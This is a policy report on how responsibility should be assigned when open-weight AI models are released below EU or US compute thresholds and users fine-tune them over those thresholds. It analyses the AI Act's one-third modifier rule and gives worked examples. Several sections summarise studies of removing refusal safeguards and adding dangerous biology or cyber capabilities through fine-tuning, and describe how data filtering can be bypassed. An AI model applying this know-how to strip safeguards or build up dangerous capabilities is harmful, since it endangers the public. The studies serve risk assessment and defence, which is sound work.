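# Responsibility for AI models released below a regulatory threshold and carried over it by their users

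## How a model can be released below a threshold and finished above it

Many government rules for advanced AI take effect at a threshold, such as a certain amount of computation or a certain score on a test of dangerous abilities. Developers whose models exceed it must test them, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft, while developers whose models stay below it owe the regulator little. This works well enough when one company trains a model, finishes it and sells access to it, but less well when a developer publishes a model below the threshold, along with the code, data and instructions for taking it further, and a stranger uses them to carry it over. The finished model has the capability that worried lawmakers, and at least two parties helped make it. AI law has not settled which of them should be responsible for it, though older law has dealt with similar questions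 about machine parts, unfinished guns, precursor chemicals and copying equipment.

### What a developer trains and what it ships

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and an architecture, which is the plan for combining them. During training, software repeatedly feeds text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted it, and adjusts the parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

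Developers can estimate training compute with simple arithmetic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual approximation for large language models, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers can also estimate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed reached in practice. The Commission accepts any method accurate to within 30%, so estimates for a model near the threshold can fall on either side of it.

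Models are trained in stages. Pre-training, the first stage and usually the largest, gives a model its general abilities. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data or tasks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that it typically uses less than 1% of pre-training compute, but it can use more. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards its successes, can also come after pre-training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists it among the factors whose relative importance has grown.

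A developer chooses how people can access its model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, gives examples ranging from closed to fully open: Google kept its Gopher model closed, OpenAI offered GPT-4 through an interface on its own servers, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.3, and the research group EleutherAI released its Pythia models fully openly. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and change the model. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers still holds the weights and can refuse a fine-tuning job. After an open-weight release, it can no longer prevent others from fine-tuning the model, and it cannot recall the copies.

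A developer may release a model's weights alone or with other materials. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that wants the lighter treatment reserved for free and open-source models has to publish the weights, information on the architecture and information on how to use the model, but not the training data. Anything else that helps a user develop the model further is therefore optional, including training code, datasets, ready-made scripts, instructions and training environments (simulated tasks on which a model can practise and receive a score). In this report, "completion tools" means optional materials that help a user carry a model over a threshold.

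Definitions of "model" tend to leave out the tools for completing one. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers and official documents in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* and proposed that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, such as an input and output interface. A training script is not obviously part of either. Publishing data can also lower the official compute total, because the European Commission's method lets a developer leave out the compute spent on generating artificial training data if the data are publicly accessible, but not if they stay private.

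### Two ways to draw the line

In this report, a regulatory threshold is the amount of training compute, or the tested capability, at which legal duties begin. Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds in general as simple decision rules under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity receives more scrutiny. Under American banking law, for example, banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision.

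Three compute figures come up again and again.

- At 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission starts to treat a model as "general-purpose", provided that it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider (the AI Act's word for whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name) then owes technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.
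- At 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The open-source exemptions from the documentation duties also fall away.
- At 10^26 FLOP, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report the results of their red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. The order is no longer in force, as Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, records, but 10^26 remains the American reference point.

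The European figures are enforceable. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. Evaluators might test whether it finds exploitable flaws in software, or whether it gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The best-known examples are company policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under which certain tested capabilities trigger stronger security and deployment controls. The AI Act's main test is formally also one of capability. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official copy, as it stood on 27 July 2026), a model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact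 capabilities", and exceeding the 10^25 figure only creates a presumption that it does. The provider of a model above that figure can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The required level of capability also changes over time, because the Act defines it as matching or exceeding the most advanced models of the day.

Although capability is what matters, regulators count operations, mostly because of timing. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it or after the public has started to use it, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls too late if the model could do serious harm or be stolen. Developers budget for compute in advance. Bommasani and colleagues add that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute and that whoever runs the data centre may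 be able to check the number. The explanatory text at the front of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, describes cumulative compute as one of several relevant approximations of capability and says the threshold is expected to change.

The proxy has many critics. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds a clear lack of consensus among researchers, some of whom would drop compute thresholds altogether. Better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations. A model can also do better with no further training if its user uses more computing power on each answer, for instance by having it try many times and keeping the best attempt. Ansari points out that the compute thresholds in his survey do not account for this at all. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported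 in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU figure within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Bommasani and colleagues argue that if regulators use compute, it may work best as an easy first filter, and they should not use it alone.

The argument for setting thresholds by compute rests on a developer who plans the whole training run, knows the total beforehand and can prepare to comply. When one party starts a model and another finishes it, the total is still easy to calculate, but it is not attributable to either party alone.

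### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the approximation above, that takes 9 × 10^24 operations. The developer uploads the weights to a public hosting site under a free licence, along with a dataset and a script for further training. The developer has tested the script on a smaller model and found that it works. The instructions state that a full run on the released model will add 2 × 10^24 operations. A user who has had no contact with the developer downloads everything, rents chips from a cloud company and runs the script to the end. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold. The same example applies to American thresholds if each operation count is ten times larger.

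| | EU version (FLOP) | US version (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Model as released | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Added by the script | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Finished model | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 |

The developer here is the upstream developer, who trains and releases the original model. The user is the downstream modifier, who changes a released model, in this case carrying it over a threshold.

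The example uses exact figures because, with a 30% margin of error, the released model might already be over the threshold. The developer tried the script only on a smaller model, so it has good reason to expect the result but has never itself held a model above the threshold. The script uses a lot of compute for fine-tuning, about 22% of the original amount, but less than the one-third at which the Commission would normally start to treat a modifier as a provider.

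If the developer had run the same script before release, the model would clearly have been over the threshold, because Recital 111 counts fine-tuning towards the total. The European Commission also treats any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the life of the same model. The final weights could be identical whether the developer or a user ran the script.

In the variant, the threshold is a capability test, such as whether the model can break into well-defended computer networks, and a model passes if it cannot. The model passes as released but fails after the user runs the script. Because the test doesn't measure compute, the script could use very little of it. The developer is also less sure of the result in advance. With a compute threshold, anyone can add nine and two before release, but trials on a smaller model only suggest how the full-sized one will score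 once somebody has finished it.

### Duties to a regulator and payment for harm

Suppose someone then uses the finished model to help shut down a hospital's computers. People will ask who was responsible, which combines two separate questions.

One question is who should have notified the authority, run the evaluations and secured the weights once the model crossed the threshold. These regulatory duties exist whether or not anything goes wrong, and a party that neglects them faces a regulator and may be fined. The other question is who pays the hospital. That is a matter of liability, which arises only after harm and usually depends on factors such as fault, causation and foreseeability. A developer can therefore meet every regulatory duty and still lose a lawsuit. A model below every threshold can also give rise to a claim, since ordinary liability law applies even to models trained with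 fewer than 10^25 operations.

The European Commission says its guidelines interpret only the AI Act and do not apply to other EU laws, including those on liability. So deciding whether the user in the example is a "provider" would not settle who compensates the hospital. Lawmakers can also treat regulatory duties and liability as substitutes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) sets out three options for dealing with people who modify models: regulate them directly, make upstream developers limit the risks of modification, or pass no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and a clearer account of how existing tort law (the law of civil wrongs) applies.

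An allocation rule determines which party is responsible for the finished capability, and on what condition. It can assign duties, liability, or both, and the two need not fall on the same party.

### Who might answer

The upstream developer is one candidate for responsibility. It supplied about 82% of the finished model's compute, wrote the script and knows the model better than anyone. Williams and colleagues observe that upstream developers are generally well resourced but unlikely to predict every modification that others will make. In the example, the developer did predict the modification and published the recipe for it.

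The downstream modifier chose to make the last change, which took the model over the threshold. Modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, and some lack the information about the original model that they would need to judge what they have made.

The hosting site and the supplier of computing power stand between the developer and the user. The hosting site stores the model's files and could take them down. Under the AI Act, the European Commission regards the developer who uploads a model, not the repository that hosts it, as the provider, though the repository could still be responsible under other laws. The supplier of computing power rented out the chips on which the user finished the model. Ansari surveys proposals that such suppliers should check who their customers are, as banks do, and keep records for regulators. These measures would not cover a user who owns enough hardware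 to finish the model without renting.

The last possibility is that nobody is responsible for the model. A legislature might accept this gap deliberately to keep the law narrow, or create it by accident. In the example, the developer performed 9 × 10^24 operations and the user performed 2 × 10^24. Both numbers are below 10^25, so a rule that counts only each party's own training run applies to neither of them.

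## What it costs to finish a model

In the invented example, the user's script added about 22% to the developer's original compute. Research on real models mostly concerns much smaller additions, some a thousandth of the original compute or less. These can improve some abilities a great deal and others hardly at all. The size of the addition affects who should be responsible for the result. The user's contribution looks minor if finishing a model takes a few thousand dollars and a downloaded script, but the user looks more like a second developer if it takes millions of dollars and a team of specialists.

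If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, the script in the EU version of the example would need about 1.4 million chip-hours, or roughly $3.5 million. The script in the US version would need ten times as much. Few individuals could pay for either. A fine-tuning run that used only 0.1% of the EU model's original compute would cost about $16,000. These figures exclude wages, data and failed attempts.

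### Large gains from small additions

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) analyses fourteen ways of improving a model after its initial training. Some fine-tune the model, for instance to teach it to use a web browser. Others, such as asking the model to reason step by step or generating many answers and choosing the best, leave its parameters unchanged.

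Researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, so the team converted the results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It equals C′ / C, where C is the compute used to train a model before it is improved, and C′ is the estimated training compute a similar model would need to match the improved model's score without the improvement.

Fine-tuning Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute. The fine-tuned model outscored GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

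| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost (share of original) | Cost of running the model (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using several tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Using a web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 on question answering | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | 1 |
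| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific data | about 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | about 10% | 1 |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the compute to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million, and 0.01% of that is $5,000. They concluded that many more people could extend a leading model's abilities than could train one.

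In the invented example, a user who fine-tunes the EU model with 0.1% of its original compute raises the total from 9 × 10^24 to 9.009 × 10^24 operations. The total is still well below 10^25, and the addition is far below the one-third set by the EU's rule for modifiers. If the gain is 5, though, the model performs on the relevant test like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning that adds 1% can carry a model over the compute threshold only if the model starts at about 9.9 × 10^24 or higher, and the 30% margin of error in the Commission's method is far larger than that gap. Fine-tuning may therefore carry a model over a capability threshold with very little added compute, even though crossing a compute threshold usually takes a large addition or a model that was already close to it.

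These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, could often calculate only a lower bound, and did not have high confidence in individual estimates. The gains also tend to be narrow. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction-following but none on many other language tests. It was also unclear how the gains would change for larger models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses a similar problem with improvements to training methods. In a hypothetical example, one method raises efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 in a run of 10^25. A figure measured on a small model in 2023 may therefore be far too high or far too low for a large model today.

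Later evidence supports the broader claim that a lot of capability can come after pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of general capability began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. This was roughly when models trained to reason at length arrived and the leading companies became more interested in reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had about the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The comparison gives no compute figure for that stage, so it doesn't show that the stage takes little compute.

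### OpenAI's attempt to finish its own model

Users can cheaply train away the safeguards on an open-weight model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that this takes too little compute to make them providers under the EU's guidelines. Adding a dangerous ability the model lacks is harder, and OpenAI measured how much harder before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025.

Developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that determined attackers will change the model first. They therefore used OpenAI's internal training software to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had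 technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a compute budget in the millions of dollars.

The team trained one version of gpt-oss on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They also trained the model to stop refusing requests. They compared it mainly with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below "High" capability in its internal risk policy. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For biology, the team also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

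In biology, the extra training raised scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The model scored one point above o3 on one of four in-house tests and below o3 on the other three. It also fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On further tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and about 3 to 5 points ahead of the DeepSeek model. In cybersecurity, the training made almost no difference. The small improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and in simulated computer networks every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models, and this contributed to its decision to release the gpt-oss models.

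This is the best evidence here that finishing a model can be difficult even for a well-funded team, but it applies less well to a model whose developer stops early. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, so Wallace and colleagues expected further reinforcement learning to bring only targeted improvements. They attributed most of the remaining failures in cybersecurity to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and ending attempts too soon, which a little specialist training would not fix. If a developer releases a model before extensive reinforcement learning, the user has much more to gain from further training. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 is a closer parallel to that case.

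The team also lists reasons it may have missed the model's full potential. Its training sets were fairly small, its supporting software was simple, and it did not try adding back the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. It also did not give the rival open-weight models the same treatment, so it underestimated their worst-case capabilities.

The study is a good reason to test a model in its finished form before release. On one of the biology tests, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after further training it beat the human experts' score. An evaluator who tested only the released version would have learned almost nothing about what a user could make from it. If a developer ships completion tools, the obvious pre-release test is to run them on the full-sized model. The developer in the invented example never did this.

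Requiring such a test has drawbacks. One that costs millions of dollars is beyond most universities and small companies. Compute thresholds also discourage testing, since running the script on the full-sized model would itself take the developer over the threshold. And a test shows only what people can do with the methods available at the time. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, with protective measures starting somewhat below the capability level that evaluators consider dangerous. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued. They warned against judging each release only by how much it adds to previous ones, because small increases can add up to a dangerous capability.

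OpenAI's imagined attacker also needed expertise, and the researchers note that a novice would probably not have enough to assemble some of their biology datasets. Completion tools can reduce the expertise needed. A published dataset or training environment saves a user the specialist work of making one, and a working script saves some of the engineering. The user then needs much less skill but the same number of computing operations, so counting operations does not capture the difference. American firearms law, by contrast, considers both the time and the skill needed to finish a gun kit.

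### Making a capability harder to add

A developer can also make the user's job more expensive. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model is harder to teach a dangerous subject later if its original training data left that subject out. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on the full dataset and others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. Their software flagged every document containing at least two suspicious terms. The strictest filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main training stage. A milder filter used a small language model to review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the compute spent on training.

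The filtered models did much worse on a multiple-choice biology test that serves as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When they tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on relevant texts, the filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times what models protected by existing post-training methods could withstand.

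That is a large improvement on safeguards that fail after a few dozen or a few hundred steps. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. The user in the invented example adds 22%, proportionally about 400 times as much, and the experiment did not test anything close to that. Filtering may therefore prevent a hobbyist from adding a capability but not a company.

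Attackers can also get around filtering with almost no effort, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool. Adding a second defence, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this, but no defence the team tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Filtering a model would therefore achieve very little if the developer then shipped it with a searchable library of the missing texts.

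OpenAI's experience suggests that filtering has to be thorough. It had removed some hazardous material from the gpt-oss training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. Halving the data on a subject is much weaker than trying to remove it, so the two studies are compatible. But a developer's statement that it "filtered the data" is weak evidence of how hard the finished capability is to add.

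### What a fully open release contains

*Deep Ignorance* is also an example of researchers sharing everything needed to repeat and extend their work. O'Brien and colleagues, who include staff of EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, published a family of models with their weights, two training datasets, and their filtering and evaluation code. One dataset contains 500 billion tokens of general text. The other contains 50 billion tokens for a final stage of pre-training, with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. One of the models was trained on unfiltered data, others were trained with different filters, and others have additional safeguards.

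The release has a scientific purpose. Researchers can compare two models that differ only in their training data and trace how the missing documents changed the models' behaviour. People can also fine-tune any of the models, continue training on the published data, or build a different filter. Many of these materials could count as completion tools if a model were just below a threshold, because people can use the same files to check a result and to build on it.

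These models are well below the regulatory thresholds. Each took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, by the usual approximation. To reach even the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, a user would have to add more than three times the original compute, and the 10^25 threshold is over 400 times the original compute. The team did not try to compete with the best models of that size, and stopped training once the models reached 50% on the biology test, where guessing would give 25%. A rule that treated all published training code and data as a sign of evasion would catch this project, though it presents almost none of the danger the thresholds address. How close a released model is to a threshold seems a better sign of evasion than how much its developer shares.

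### Why compute says less than it used to

The training total also leaves out the computation that users perform when they run a model. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that compensates with longer reasoning or repeated attempts. The first figure is the old American reporting threshold, and the second is well below the European one.

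The savings vary a lot by task. In the 2023 survey, picking from 100 answers with a trained checker was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute on a mathematics test, though running the model took 200 times as much compute. Wallace and colleagues gained much less from similar methods. Having several copies of gpt-oss vote on biology questions did not help, and none of the additional methods they tried in cybersecurity added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

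A modifier pays for fine-tuning once and can share the result, while a user who has the model reason for longer pays for the extra computation on every question. Even a 200-fold increase in that computation may be cheap for somebody with a single target. Extra computation at run time is also hard to fit into a rule about modified models, because the user has not modified the model.

Better training methods have weakened the measure further. In December 2026, Kaplan published internal figures on the progress of Anthropic's Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. The operation count includes reinforcement learning and other later training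 as well as pre-training, according to a clarification from Anthropic that backslashN passed on in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply to that post stresses the word "most", since the largest Claude models may well have used more.

A threshold of 10^26 can miss some of the most capable models in the world even when one company does all the training. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew this conclusion in remarks reported by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better algorithms, and that regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers to 10^25, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The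 lower threshold would bring more finished models under the rules, but a developer could still release a model trained with 9 × 10^24 and leave its users to do the training that takes it over the threshold.

Pretraining loss is one possible supplement to compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use limits based on loss and other measurements to decide when to slow down. Loss reflects improvements in pretraining that an operation count misses. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. But developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, and Lorica reports Anthropic's argument that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of that later stage. The problem is worse when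 one party starts a model and another finishes it, because a loss limit would cover only the developer's part.

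## The European Union's rule: a modifier who adds a third of the compute

The AI Act does not specify when a person who modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its provider. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission said that, as a rough guide, modifiers become providers if they use more than a third as much compute as the original training did. This works tolerably for models that already pose systemic risk, because the original developer has had to assess them, but badly for a model released just below 10^25 FLOP. In the invented example, the most likely result is that nobody owes the systemic-risk duties for the finished model.

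Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, so it could reject the Commission's reading. But the Commission alone enforces the duties on model providers, and it has said it will follow its own guidelines. It can demand information, evaluate models, ask a provider to recall a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

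The one-third test seems not to have changed in its first year. In May 2026 the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 text. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal Commission note, lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, though two months later Bertuzzi found no commitment to a new figure. The AI Office has also answered further questions about modified models. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office explains that duties may shift with how much a model is modified and who has operational control of the result.

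### Who counts as a provider

If company A commissions a model from company B and releases it under its own name, A is the provider. When a consortium develops a model, its coordinator is usually the provider. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Uploading the weights to a public repository counts, and so does using a model internally for something essential to a service for other people.

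People who finish a model and keep it for purely private use do none of this, so they are not providers, however much compute they add. The rule does not cover an attacker who finishes a model to break into a hospital's network and has no reason to publish it. Criminal law covers the break-in, but nobody is required to evaluate the model beforehand.

A developer can also pass on the role of provider by first supplying a model outside the EU and clearly declaring that the EU market is excluded. A company that then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider.

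### How the one-third test works

The Commission asks whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original training compute for the modification is an "indicative criterion" for such a change, so it does not settle every case. The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same extra data takes more compute on a larger model. People who modify large models would therefore reach a fixed limit sooner than people who make the same change to small ones.

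The European Commission describes the test more narrowly in its answers to common questions, where modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third of the original compute. This matters when a change takes little compute. A user who adds a dangerous ability with 0.1% of the original compute is far below one third, but has arguably changed the model's capabilities significantly, which would be enough to make them a provider under the guidelines. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who write as compliance professionals in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, treat the broader question of whether the change is significant as the overriding one. They add that during the public consultation critics raised the problem of consequential changes that take little compute, and that the AI Office acknowledged it.

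A developer could put a great deal of compute into completion tools, such as a training kit, without adding to anyone's total, because much of that compute doesn't count. Developers can leave out compute used for experiments that only teach their staff better methods, such as the trial on a smaller model in the invented example. They can also leave out compute used to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, or a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the released model learns from.

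For a model without systemic risk, "training compute" means only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The total for the 10^25 threshold also includes other compute, such as that used to generate private training data. A reinforcement learning script can spend much of its compute generating attempts at tasks, so it might add more to the 10^25 total than to the one-third calculation, depending on how the Commission classifies those attempts.

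If modifiers cannot determine or estimate the original compute, their limit is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, if it does not. The lower limit can reverse the result in the invented example. A user who knows that the released model took 9 × 10^24 operations has a limit of 3 × 10^24, and the script stays under it. If the developer keeps the figure secret and the user cannot estimate it, the limit falls to 3.3 × 10^22. The script uses about 60 times that much, so the user takes on a provider's duties, which the developer could have prevented by publishing the figure.

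Those duties are modest if the original model did not pose systemic risk. The modifier has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and public summary have to cover only the new training data. If the original model did pose systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, so the modifier also has to meet all the systemic-risk duties.

The Commission justifies the heavier duties by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. By implication, the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should allow for them in its risk assessment. This division of labour is sensible if the original provider has to make such an assessment, but a developer whose model stays below 10^25 does not have to.

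### The invented example under the EU rule

If the user in the invented example publishes the finished model, they are not a provider under the one-third criterion, because the script added only 22% of the original compute.

The finished model is nevertheless over the threshold, because the compute used to produce existing weights counts towards the total for any model built from them. The total here is 1.1 × 10^25, so the Act's presumption of high-impact capabilities applies. Under the guidelines, a model enters the systemic-risk category as soon as it meets the condition, and "its provider" must comply from then on, but it is not obvious who this model's provider is.

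The user's compute is hard to attribute to the upstream developer. Before the main training run, providers have to estimate the compute that they themselves will use, and the Commission treats later work as part of the same model only if it is done by the provider or on its behalf. Recital 111 also refers to activities "prior to deployment", whereas the user ran the script after release. The best argument for attributing the compute to the developer is that, under the guidelines' annex, providers should generally count all compute that "contributed or will contribute" to the model's capabilities, and this developer published the exact run and knew what it would add. But if that phrase covered strangers' compute, every open-weight developer would have to forecast what the public might do with its model, and the separate rule for modifiers would make little sense.

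The Commission has two other ways to impose the systemic-risk duties on someone. It could argue that the script changed the model significantly even though it used less than a third of the original compute. The user would then be the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP and take on all of those duties. This argument is stronger in the variant with a capability threshold, where the modification enables the model to break into well-defended networks. That user may have used far less compute and still be more likely to count as a provider. Alternatively, the Commission could designate the released model as posing systemic risk if it judged the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The upstream developer would take on the duties once informed of the decision, but other people would already have copies of the model by then.

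If the released model took B operations to train, a user needs to add 10^25 − B to reach the threshold. That is more than B/3 whenever B is below 7.5 × 10^24, so anyone who carries such a model over the threshold in one step also exceeds the one-third limit. The gap is confined to models released with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, and a single modification within the limit can take them to at most about 1.33 × 10^25. A developer that wanted to avoid the rules would aim for this narrow range.

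The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), published in April, contained a condition for this case. If the original model's training compute was below 10^25 FLOP, the combined total was above it, and the modifier knew or should have known the original figure, the modifier would become the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to assess the whole finished model afresh. The Commission reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the systemic risks. The final guidelines omit the condition without explaining why.

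There was a case for removing it. Under the draft, a user who spent around $100,000, at the prices used earlier, to add 0.6% more compute to a model trained with 9.95 × 10^24 operations would have taken on the duties of a frontier developer. The developer who did the other 99.4% would have had none of those duties. The draft overburdened small modifiers, but the final text leaves some models unassessed. Whether the original developer had planned the crossing made no difference under either text.

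| Version of the example | Is the user a provider? | Who owes the systemic-risk duties? |
|---|---|---|
| User adds 22% and publishes the result | Probably not | Probably nobody |
| Same facts under the April 2025 draft | Yes | The user, if the original compute was knowable |
| User adds 44% and publishes the result | Yes | The user |
| User adds 44% and keeps the result for private use | No | Nobody |
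| Developer hires the user to run the script | No | The developer |

### Repeated changes and work for the developer

A user could split a large modification into smaller ones. The law firm Orrick points out in its client briefing *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the guidelines do not settle whether one modifier's successive changes add up. It advises modifiers to keep a running total of their compute, since the Commission counts an original model's compute cumulatively over the model's whole life. Adding up the changes seems right for a single modifier, because otherwise anyone could avoid the criterion by saving the model halfway through and treating the rest as a new modification.

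Successive changes by people who don't know each other are harder to deal with. Suppose three people in turn each download the latest version of the model in the example, add 30% to its compute and publish the result. The total rises from 9 × 10^24 to about 1.98 × 10^25, more than double the original, yet none of them has added a third to the model they started from. Adding their contributions together would make the last person responsible for work by people they may never have met.

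If the developer runs the script itself after release, or pays a contractor to run it, the result is still the developer's model, however large the modification. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) identifies this as a change from the draft, in which a provider's own large modifications could create a new model. The developer in the example would therefore have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total would pass 10^25.

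The guidelines do not define "on behalf of". A user who has no contract, payment or instructions from the developer and acts for their own purposes probably falls outside it, even if they follow a published script exactly. If the developer gave computing credits to whoever finished its model, those users would come closer to acting on its behalf. The Commission names control over the weights as one factor that may help decide who made a modification. A company that fine-tunes a model for customers on its own servers keeps that control. An open-weight developer gives it up by publishing the weights, which on this factor makes the developer less likely to be responsible for later modifications.

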